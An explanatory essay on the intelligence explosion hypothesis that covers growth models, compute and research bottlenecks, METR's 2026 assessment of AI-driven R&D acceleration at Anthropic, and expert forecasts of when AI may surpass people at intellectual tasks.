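The absence of a singularity is not very reassuring, though. *Against the singularity hypothesis* treats the accelerating growth of a quantity and a break in human history as separate parts of the hypothesis, and neither requires anything to become infinite. If an AI workforce made research ten times faster and the pace then stayed constant, each year would still bring a decade's worth of progress.

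### What the equations leave out

When A stands for efficiency, the equations describe a growing number of equally able researchers. Good had in mind a series of machines, each smarter than the one before, which nobody has yet properly modelled. Ord calls the growth in the number of researchers a labour explosion and treats it as a rough lower bound, because AI systems that could choose between becoming cheaper and becoming smarter would presumably do some of both.

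Intelligence has no natural unit, so whether its growth is exponential can depend on the choice of scale. Chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line according to Elo ratings, the standard measure of a player's strength. But Elo ratings are logarithmic, and the same programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Whether there is a singularity depends much less on the scale, because if a number becomes infinite, so does its logarithm.

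Some measures could reach infinity without anything dramatic happening. METR's time horizon would be infinite if a model never failed at the kinds of task in METR's collection, but the model might still be bad at everything else. Unlimited efficiency might not help much with work that no computer can score, such as planning a wedding.

### Software, chips and the whole economy

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, use the term "software explosion" for the case where AI improves only software and the amount of compute stays fixed. It could be very fast because nobody has to build new hardware. In an AI-technology explosion, AI also designs better chips, but factories have to adapt before they can make them. In a full-stack explosion, AI and robots also take over production, including the chip factories and whatever supplies them.

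The slower loops could still run if progress from software alone fizzled out. They add compute, which the derivation of r held constant, so the AI workforce would grow even if it became no more efficient. These loops would probably start more gradually because each generation takes longer.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate the size and speed of a software explosion. They start with AI that can replace every researcher at a company with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. They then run many simulations with values drawn at random from three ranges:

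| Assumption | Range | Middle value |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 times | 8 times |
| Returns ratio | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Room for improvement before software reaches its limits | 6 to 16 factors of ten | none given |

Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that at least three years of progress at the recent pace would happen within one year, and about a 40% chance that it would happen within four months. They put the chance of at least ten years of progress within one year at about 20%. For comparison, three years separated GPT-2, which could barely hold a train of thought, from the first ChatGPT. These figures count progress from software and compute together. Because Davidson and Houlden attribute only half of recent progress to software, software alone would need six years of its usual gains to match three years of total progress.

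In one scenario, six years of AI progress happen in one year. A company that started with 30,000 AI researchers as good as top experts, thinking 30 times as fast as people, might end up with 30 million that were far better than any expert and thought 120 times as fast as people. This estimate depends on a rough conversion from computing efficiency into skill, which nobody has been able to check.

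Even in this model, research depends heavily on compute for experiments. Davidson and Houlden give labour a share α of the weight in research and give compute the rest. In the worked case with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, setting α to one half reduces r from 1.2 to 0.9, which is too low for an explosion. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and are least sure how far software is from its limits.

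Other views are further apart. According to Davidson and Houlden, Bostrom thought it plausible that AI could go from human level to superintelligence within days or weeks, while Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software explosion would improve algorithms by much more than a factor of ten. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, has about eight months between an AI that outdoes the best programmers and one that far outdoes the best AI researchers. In Davidson and Houlden's model, the chance of a software explosion faster than the one in *AI 2027* is very roughly 20%.

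The wider loops could run further. Davidson and colleagues suggest that effective compute, meaning the amount of compute multiplied by how efficiently software uses it, could grow by 20 to 30 factors of ten before reaching physical limits. That is far more than the 6 to 16 for software in the simulations, though it is at least as speculative. Technology in general could also speed up without any such loop. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect something like a century of technological progress in a decade once AI can meaningfully replace human researchers, even if compute stops growing and AI never improves itself.

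The type of explosion would also affect who gains power from it. One company with enough data centres could produce a software explosion by itself, before its rivals or government knew how far it had got. A full-stack explosion would need chip factories, machine tools, minerals and electricity from many countries, so more countries would have bargaining power.

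## What could slow or stop the explosion

A software explosion stalls if an essential part of AI research does not speed up with the rest. That part could be human judgement or the wait for a free computer.

### Work that AI does not speed up

Suppose that 80% of the work in AI research goes 100 times faster and the other 20% takes as long as before. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 20.8, so research as a whole goes only 4.8 times faster. Even if the automated part took no time, research would go only five times faster. For the same reason, software developers who code much faster release only a little more software.

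But the human share need not stay at 20%. If AI learns to do half of that work as fast as it does the rest, the project takes 10.9 days, which is 9 times faster than at the start. If only 1% is left to people, it takes two days, which is 50 times faster. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models better AI as both getting more research out of each unit of compute and shrinking the share of tasks that only people can do. The paper also assumes that the tasks complement each other, so efficiency alone eventually stops helping, and progress then depends on how fast the human share shrinks.

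A company can also reorganise the work so that the slow step happens less often. If a senior researcher needs a day to assess each experiment, AI agents could run a hundred small ones and show her only the best three. The company would lose some of her judgement, but it might accept that if it were racing competitors. The evidence review *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an explosion if automation advances quickly enough, though it calls the evidence for this indirect.

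Adding researchers speeds up a project less when its steps have to happen in order. If a project needs ten training runs, each a week long and each based on the result of the last, it takes ten weeks whether there are ten researchers or ten million. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* treats this as a source of delay separate from the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

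### Experiments that need compute

AI researchers also need compute to test their ideas, and a software explosion would multiply the researchers without adding compute. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company producing the same amount of research at the lowest cost will use σ% more compute per researcher. The two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

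A standard formula for research effort F, with compute K and labour L given equal weight, is

F = (½ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ · L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is 1, this becomes the square root of K times L. If labour grows while compute stays fixed, research effort rises as follows.

| σ | 100 times the labour | A million times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 times the effort | 2 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 1,000 times |
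| 2 | 30 times | 250,000 times |

With an elasticity of 0.5, even an unlimited number of AI researchers could at most double the pace of progress. The elasticity might be high because clever researchers can learn more from each experiment, or low because good ideas eventually need an expensive test.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. As compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, the companies increased their compute per employee more than proportionally, which gave an estimate of 2.58 for σ. At that value, a shortage of compute would not stop an explosion.

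However, a company that wants to improve a frontier model may need experiments close to that model's size, and frontier models have grown faster than compute has become cheaper. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second version, in which the input is the number of frontier-sized experiments a company can run. This gave an elasticity of −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. At an elasticity of zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the number of experiments also grows. An explosion would then require progress to make further progress easier even with a constant number of human researchers, which they find fairly implausible.

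Both results come from the same 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the data are too poor to decide between them. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they took a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This makes the number of frontier experiments constant, although the second version is supposed to measure how companies adjusted that number. The headcounts include people who do no research, and many of the wages are estimates from job advertisements and salary websites.

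Whitfill and Wu say that all their checks gave qualitatively similar results, but their first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently. The new estimate is below 1, but too close to it to be sure that the true value is too. Even perfect records from those years might not settle the question, because no company in 2024 had tried anything like a millionfold increase in researchers.

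People who doubt that compute is a serious brake usually reply that researchers can test ideas on small models and extrapolate. If experiments at a thousandth of the frontier's size are good enough, a company can run a thousand times as many. But this is a one-off gain, and if frontier models keep growing, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating. In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), research fellow James Tillman points out that some of the most important advances pay off only at large scale, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models. An AI researcher with a small budget for experiments might try such an idea, see no benefit and drop it.

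Some parts of an AI system are much cheaper to experiment on than others. An agent can try hundreds of versions of a harness, the software around a model, in a day and keep the best. Feedback is slow and expensive in pre-training, the long first stage when a model learns from huge amounts of text, so *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026) predicts that agents will find it relatively hard to improve. AI could therefore get rapidly better at using existing models while the models themselves improved much more slowly.

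*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists data and the compute for running AI researchers as further possible shortages. Running AI researchers also leaves less compute for experiments, since a chip can't do both at once. Compute is therefore probably the most serious obstacle to a software explosion, but how serious depends on whether experiments must grow along with frontier models. If they must, the limited data suggest that a software explosion is impossible, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, but nobody outside the AI companies knows whether they must.

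### Ideas that get harder to find

Even with enough compute, research slows if the easy discoveries run out. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom and colleagues (2020) found that research effort rose substantially across many industries, products and firms, while progress per researcher fell sharply. The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years for half a century, but keeping that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

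Asterisk's *Ideas Aren’t Getting Harder to Find*, a reply to this study, calls chips perhaps the study's most compelling evidence. But chips also support the case for an explosion surprisingly well. Chip density doubled every two years for forty years, which makes 20 doublings, or about a millionfold improvement. Research effort rose 18-fold, a little over four doublings, so each doubling of effort produced almost five doublings of density. If denser chips had multiplied the number of chip designers in the same proportion, as more efficient software would multiply AI researchers, chip design would have exploded. Most industries offer weaker support for an explosion, because few products have improved by close to a millionfold.

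The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas examined AI spending in *Are we approaching an intelligence explosion?* (2026). According to Smith's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), they found that AI progress had accelerated but that each unit of it cost more than the last. They also estimated an economic model of recursive self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely.

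The rising price of progress is weaker evidence against an explosion than it looks. Companies paid that price mostly while people did the research, and an explosion would begin when AI made research much cheaper. Intelligence also has no natural unit, so the price of a unit of progress depends on the scale used. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* concludes that diminishing returns would not prevent an explosion, but warns that the data are limited and the models stylised. Ramez Naam, a technologist and science fiction writer, estimates in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

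### Chips, electricity and the pace of physical trials

If software improvements ran out, further progress would depend on more hardware. A new chip factory takes years to build. AI chips also need fast memory close by, because a processor sits idle until its data arrives, and three companies make nearly all of this type of memory. AI could design a better memory chip quickly, but somebody would still have to install the machines that make it.

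Electricity supply is also slow to expand. The International Energy Agency expects data centres to use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 485 in 2025, according to Heffernan in *Thoughts on Thinking*. That growth of about 14% a year is very fast for an electricity system, but very slow compared with an intelligence explosion. Data centres would still use only about 3% of the world's electricity in 2030, so the difficulty is building power stations and connections quickly enough. More efficient chips would get more computing out of the same power.

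The rest of the economy's machinery also has limited room to improve. The philosopher Magnus Vinding points out in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* that most machines and power technologies already reach 15 to 40% of the maximum efficiency that physics allows. An engine at 40% of that maximum can double its efficiency at most once, however clever its designer.

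These shortages cannot prevent a software explosion, but they would slow the wider feedback loops that run through chip design and robot factories, and would limit what a superintelligence could do outside the data centre.

Physical trials are slow for a different reason. A drug company that wants to know whether patients are still alive after five years has to wait five years. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) extends this point to intelligence. He suspects that nobody can get good at solving problems without a source of them, and that the only source is slow, laborious contact with the real world. If he is right, an AI shut in a data centre could become superb at AI research but remain mediocre at running a hospital.

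In the same Forethought discussion as Tillman, Tom Davidson considers whether AI might excel in the laboratory but not in the real world, and doubts that this would stop an explosion. His view conflicts with Reed's argument less than it seems to. A data centre supplies plenty of problems in AI research and mathematics, so Reed's argument does little to rule out an explosion in those fields. It is a much more convincing reason to think the explosion might not extend to every intellectual task.

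### The physical limit on computation

Physics also sets an upper limit on computation. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark cites Seth Lloyd's 2000 calculation that quantum mechanics limits a system with energy E to 4E/h elementary operations per second, where h is Planck's constant. If a one-kilogram computer could use the energy of its entire mass, mc², the limit would be about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second.

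A present-day AI chip manages something like 10¹⁵ operations per second, about 35 factors of ten below Lloyd's limit. Closing that gap would take nearly 120 doublings, or well over two centuries at one doubling every two years. An intelligence explosion might speed this up greatly, but Lloyd's computer would be more like a nuclear fireball than a laptop, so engineering problems would stop progress long before it reached his limit.

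The limits of software are probably much closer, though nobody knows where they are. One estimate uses Chinchilla scaling, a formula that relates a model's performance to its size and training data. It implies that an ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and learn for a million years, which Tillman doubts. Ord compares growth towards any such limit to an S-shaped curve, which looks explosive at first and then flattens. If the curve flattens many factors of ten above its start, most of the growth could still be explosive.

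### Whether one project could outrun the economy

The economist Robin Hanson finds it implausible that a small team, with resources that are tiny on a global scale, could find one big innovation in AI software and, together with its AI system, quickly outgrow everyone else (reprinted in Muehlhauser, 2016, *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*). He argues that progress usually comes from many small innovations, made in many places, which spread as firms buy from and copy each other.

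Vinding makes a related argument in *When Machines Improve Machines*. He says machines that improve machines are nothing new, because new tools have always helped to build the next ones. He quotes Naam's 2010 example of Intel, whose engineers used computers with its latest chips to design the next ones. Despite this feedback loop, Intel's growth slowed as it got bigger. If a million times as many agents suddenly worked on software, Vinding argues, hardware production and energy would soon become the bottlenecks. Removing those would take the whole economy, so he thinks the main question is whether the economy can grow explosively.

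Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this at length on a blog in 2008. Yudkowsky replied that human brains did the improving in every earlier loop, and they stayed the same even as, for example, Intel's chips became thousands of times faster. An AI that redesigns itself improves its own ability to redesign, so the history of companies and economies may be a poor guide to its progress.

Yudkowsky's reply answers the Intel example well, but it doesn't show that a single project would keep the gains to itself. So far, AI has developed more as Hanson expected. Advances have mostly been numerous and expensive, and rivals have usually caught up within months. But frontier companies no longer start with tiny resources, and one that kept its best model to itself would not be sharing innovations as Hanson's argument requires. If its research also ran ten times faster, a three-month lead would equal two and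 a half years of progress at the old pace.

Vinding's bottlenecks do not rule out a rapid change shared by everyone. Hanson himself has argued that the world economy could move to a much higher growth rate, as it has before.

### Whether an explosion is needed at all

Smith asks whether the dispute matters much. In the three years to late 2026, AI went from making mistakes in simple addition to solving problems that no mathematician had been able to solve, and nobody counts this as an intelligence explosion. If progress continues at this pace, he expects machines to be better than people in most domains within a fairly small number of years, even without a runaway loop.

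Steady progress could also have sudden effects. Smith points out that firms tend to adopt a technology once it is worth the money, and that most of the gain then comes quickly. Electrification worked this way. An employer who can't check an AI agent's work may have no use for one that gets a job right 90% of the time but be glad to pay for one that gets it right 99.9% of the time. Even if agents improved smoothly from one level to the other, demand for the people who did the job could fall within a year or two.

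Smith also thinks slowing AI down would do little about an explosion. If one begins once AI reaches a certain level of ability, halving the pace of progress might move the date from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. He doubts that governments could stop progress completely, or that AI safety research could keep up once an explosion had begun. But a few years may matter more than he allows, because a government could use them to pass a law or build up an inspectorate. It would have far less chance to do either if several years of progress happened within months.

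His forecast also depends on ordinary progress continuing at its recent pace, which has relied on companies buying much more compute each year. Shortages of chips and electricity cannot prevent a software explosion, but they could slow ordinary progress considerably. AI would then have to make up the difference by improving its own software.

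## How much AI is speeding up AI research today

Anthropic improved its models about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as it had before, and its use of AI was probably the main reason. This is the central finding of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Figures from inside OpenAI and Google make AI look far less capable at everyday research, but the two sets of results are easier to reconcile than they seem.

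### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October, METR's researchers studied data that Anthropic normally keeps secret. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reproduces the list of this data, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training efficiency and compute, counts of code, and about 15 interviews with key staff. Two Anthropic researchers met the team often and helped with the analysis. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes a separate arrangement that gives a METR team access similar to an employee's so that it can assess risks.

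The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score so that researchers can compare models tested on different benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement is that the present pace is about double that of March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

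The new trend is 29 points a year, which implies the old one was about 15. Ramez Naam notes in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that each five-point rise on Epoch's index has coincided with roughly a doubling of METR's 80% time horizon. If the same were true of Anthropic's index, the time horizon's doubling time would have fallen from about four months to about two.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the present acceleration to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), though this number is very uncertain and METR thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace would have reached about 1.2 without AI. So AI made progress at Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Most of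 this speedup came from people using AI as an assistant, rather than from AI doing research by itself.

The researchers also looked for anything that might stop progress within the next 12 months, such as a lack of ideas, data or compute for experiments. They saw no significant bottleneck, but they changed their minds several times as new information arrived and are not confident in the conclusion. Anthropic's compute was still growing, so the finding is weak evidence about a software explosion, in which compute stays fixed.

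METR's researchers thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research tends to bring diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on more compute. That makes it less likely that their expectations inflated the estimate. They still disagree about how to interpret the evidence.

### What a reader can check

Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose only that material had been removed and whether its findings depended on that material, which they do. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement much more than is ideal.

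Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints. He argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. The worry is reasonable, but keeping the details secret also leaves a company that was about to sell shares to the public in charge of what the public learned about its research. Naam calls the secrecy irresponsible, and Mowshowitz wants Congress to ask for the full report.

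McCandlish promised an analysis by Anthropic, including where the company stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that mid-July's models posed low catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Based on her reading of the report and the policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

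Readers can at least examine the chart of scores. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, redraws it in several ways, for instance with only the public models. A sudden jump when Anthropic's large Mythos models appeared, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fits the data quite well. The difference matters because a one-off jump could come from training a bigger model, whereas AI speeding up research should produce a lasting rise in the growth rate.

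METR's estimate also depends on models that outsiders can't test. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the document accompanying the model, put the speed-up at at least 1.5 times in September. The later card for Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher mainly because it includes newer, unreleased models.

Part of the acceleration may also be Anthropic catching up. Naam argues that the company started behind the frontier, and a company that is behind can improve quickly by adopting methods its rivals have already shown to work. METR lists an unusually slow start between 2023 and 2025 among the reasons its estimate might be too high. Epoch's index, which covers many companies, gives some support to this view. In data up to 1 September 2026, the best public score rose by about 14 points a year since September 2024, close to Anthropic's old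 rate. However, the index excludes unreleased models, so an acceleration inside the companies would appear late.

A new way of training models can speed up AI progress even if people do all the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of progress and tested how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. Three of the four measures had clearly sped up, mostly because of reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

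### Code, research and the companies' own figures

Anthropic's own figures for Claude's part in its work are more flattering. *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, compared with under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading, which makes the figure hard to interpret.

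How much AI speeds up research depends on what people do with the time it saves them, so the speed-up can't be calculated from AI's share of the code alone. If Claude writes four-fifths of a company's code and people write as much as before, the company produces five times as much code. If people write only a fifth of what they used to, it produces the same amount as before, but they have more time for other work.

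The quantity of code is a little more informative. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR concluded that coding agents alone had probably more than doubled how much an Anthropic researcher gets done. He assumed that the code was no wordier than before and that each line was as valuable, and some of his colleagues disagree.

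His assumption about code quality matters a lot. Suppose that research output is proportional to the cube root of the amount of useful code, with everything else unchanged. Eight times as much useful code would then double output. But if AI writes two lines where a person would have written one, eight times as much code is only four times as much useful code, and output rises by about 59%.

OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people still had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Such a system can still save a researcher plenty of time, but it can't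 yet handle a project unsupervised.

### Asking the researchers themselves

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than any of these. Those who used its most capable internal model estimated, on average, that AI made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A few months earlier, with Claude Mythos 5, the average was about half that.

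METR treats the answers as very weak evidence because they came from informal polls on the company's Slack, which staff answered with little effort. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised a survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports for its small sample and how it framed the questions.

People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a randomised trial in early 2025, METR (2025) found that software developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI tools, yet believed the tools made them faster. Coding agents have improved so much since then that the 19% is out of date, but the developers' misjudgement is still a good reason to distrust a figure of 12.

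Even if the figure of 12 is accurate, it would be compatible with METR's estimate. If AI makes people 12 times as fast at 55% of the work that determines the pace of research, and the rest takes as long as before, research overall goes only about twice as fast.

AI can also speed up work more than it increases the work's value. A researcher may ask an agent for a dozen charts when she would previously have drawn one, and she may learn very little from the extra eleven. She would then be making charts 12 times as fast without her research becoming 12 times as good. METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately in its spring 2026 survey of people's AI use, though it warned that people struggle to answer either kind of question accurately.

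### Sixteen minutes of real research

Naam prefers data on which tasks succeed. OpenAI published its success rates for tasks of different lengths in September, with a longer series in November, and Google released a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model. From these he calculated 80% horizons of about nine minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for failures caused by ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools.

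On METR's tasks, Claude Mythos Preview reached an 80% horizon of about four hours in early 2026. Extrapolations from benchmark scores give newer models even longer horizons, and Naam finds that they exceed OpenAI's real figure by a factor of 33, which implies almost nine hours.

Some of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled people who may never have seen the program before. A researcher at OpenAI knows her own code and might finish up to ten times sooner, so a task that takes a newcomer nine hours could take her less than an hour. This leaves a gap of roughly a factor of three, and Naam attributes much of it to the messiness of real work. A benchmark task has to be clear enough for a computer to mark, but a request in a company may be vague, and whether the result is any good may depend on what a colleague is doing.

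If OpenAI's internal horizon doubled every four months, it would reach the present benchmark figure in about 20 months, since a factor of 33 is about five doublings. But Naam finds that it grew much more slowly from June to October, so the gap is widening. This slow growth is stronger evidence than the short horizon itself, although the tasks may not have stayed equally hard. People tend to give a better assistant harder work, so the measured success rate may hardly change.

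His figures are a serious objection to the claim that AI can already run a research project unaided, but a weaker one to METR's estimate, because an agent that can reliably do a 16-minute job can do it thousands of times a day, and a researcher can catch many of its mistakes. Anthropic's staff similarly told METR that AI was speeding up their work mostly by helping them with it.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents something closer to a whole project. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome.

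Two projects are a small sample, and people who have just answered a question themselves may judge other answers harshly. Stronger models have also come out since July. Still, the result fits what Naam found, because the agents could write and run the code but failed to produce research that an expert would accept. Counting merged code would measure their success at coding but miss that failure.

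### How strong the loop is

In an introduction to a paper on the economics of recursive self-improvement, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham of METR ask how much AI may accelerate research and whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain the acceleration.

Naam estimated in September that the feedback loop, in which better AI speeds up AI research, is five to ten times too weak to cause runaway improvement. If it is five times too weak, a 10% improvement in AI leads to a further 2%, then 0.4%, and the total never exceeds 12.5%. At that strength, AI would still give research a useful boost.

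This can be true even if AI has made research at Anthropic 1.6 times as fast. That speedup took several years of rapid improvement in the models and enormous amounts of compute. The loop is weaker if models must improve more for each further gain in speed. Naam also argues that research may need some of AI's help just to maintain its pace.

As part of his September case, Naam argued that there was no sign of acceleration. In November he accepted that Anthropic had sped up, but attributed much of this to catching up. He also cites Garicano and Imas, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the recent acceleration in AI. METR is confident that training compute was not responsible, but higher spending on staff, data and experiments could still have contributed. Naam says he could be wrong, and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

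### What the start of an explosion would look like

If Anthropic makes two years' worth of progress at its old pace in each of the next three years, AI will have raised the pace once, but the feedback loop will be too weak to raise it again. If the company instead makes three years' worth, then five, then nine, while its staff and compute grow no faster than before, something like an intelligence explosion will be under way. METR has seen signs that some growth rates have recently risen further, which is one reason it thinks its estimate may be too low. But one year of data can't distinguish a one-time speedup from continuing acceleration.

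Benchmark scores would be a poor measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Scores could rise quickly on work that a computer can mark while research that needs judgement hardly improved. They could also miss an acceleration as hard tests run out. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) finds that public models are quickly getting better at skills relevant to AI research, and that these skills are becoming harder to measure.

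A better test is how much compute a company needs to train a model of a given ability. If that amount halves in a year, then in eight months, then in five, research is accelerating, and the scale of the benchmark matters much less. Researchers would still have to account for extra staff and experiments before attributing the acceleration to AI. METR had Anthropic's records of training efficiency, but outsiders have little more than METR's conclusion that it observed no strong diminishing returns.

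Generation times, which Ord suggested companies might have to report, would also help. METR's report refers to three unreleased models, whose training finished in July, in August to September, and in September to October. These dates don't establish that a new generation arrives every month or two, because a company can train several models side by side. dprkay suspects that two of the versions on the chart are different stages of models that Anthropic has already released. The dates also don't show how much Model 2 helped to build Model 4, or whether Model 4 would have arrived later without it.

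## When machines might overtake people at all intellectual tasks

Forecasts made in 2026 range from 2027 to the middle of the century. Forecasters ask experts, extend a measured trend, or model how AI speeds up AI research. Their dates differ partly because they use different methods and partly because they are predicting different events.

Even old forecasts can be hard to judge. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that people would be able to create machines with superhuman intelligence within thirty years, as the newsletter Telling the Future recalls. He was wrong about the thirty years, since GPT-4, the best model of 2023, failed about half the time at programming tasks that take a person four minutes. But Vinge also wrote that he would be surprised if such machines appeared before 2005 or after 2030, and that forecast can't be judged yet.

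Tegmark reports that most of the AI researchers at his 2015 conference put the odds of human-level AI "during our lifetime" above 50%. This forecast is even harder to check, because a researcher who was 30 at the time might live until 2070. The attendees had also accepted an invitation to discuss the future of AI, so they were probably more inclined than their colleagues to expect human-level AI.

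### Asking experts

The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has questioned researchers who have published at leading AI conferences since 2016. It asks some when there will be a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply.

| Survey | Median year for every task | Median year for every occupation |
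|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the 2023 round of the AI Impacts survey, which had 2,778 respondents. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts published the latest round in September 2026, when the answers were already more than 18 months old.

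The two columns can't both be right. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can also do every occupation. Yet in the latest round, the date for occupations is 56 years later than the date for tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, suggests that automating all labour also requires firms to put the machines to use. That would explain a long delay, but survey respondents are told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption.

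Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large, though they suspect that the wording and definitions contribute. One likely reason is that people who get the occupations question start by considering particular jobs, such as surgeon, and naming one that they expect to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about such a job probably leads them to choose a later date than people who consider "every task" in the abstract.

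So the researchers came up with their dates while answering the survey. Most of them build or study models for a living and may never have thought about either question before. The dates could easily be wrong by decades. The changes between rounds are better evidence, because the wording stayed the same and both dates have moved much earlier since 2022. The date for tasks moved most between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, when ChatGPT came out.

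Survey results also depend on who answers. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses for the latest round and got replies from about 10%. It probably reached too few researchers at frontier companies, which now publish much less at conferences, and those researchers might have answered very differently. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. More than half of the staff also thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, but only 5% of American workers thought so about their own. Anthropic's employees see models before the public does, but people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to take a job there.

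*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) defines AGI more exactly, as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The panel includes AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with unusually good records at predicting events of all kinds. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median forecast for the year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

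Experts gave a 25% chance that AGI would come by 2039 if it came before 2100, and an 80% chance that it would come before 2100. If the medians are treated as one person's forecast, the overall chance of AGI by 2039 is only 20% (0.8 × 0.25). It rises to 40% by 2050 and reaches 50% in about 2057.

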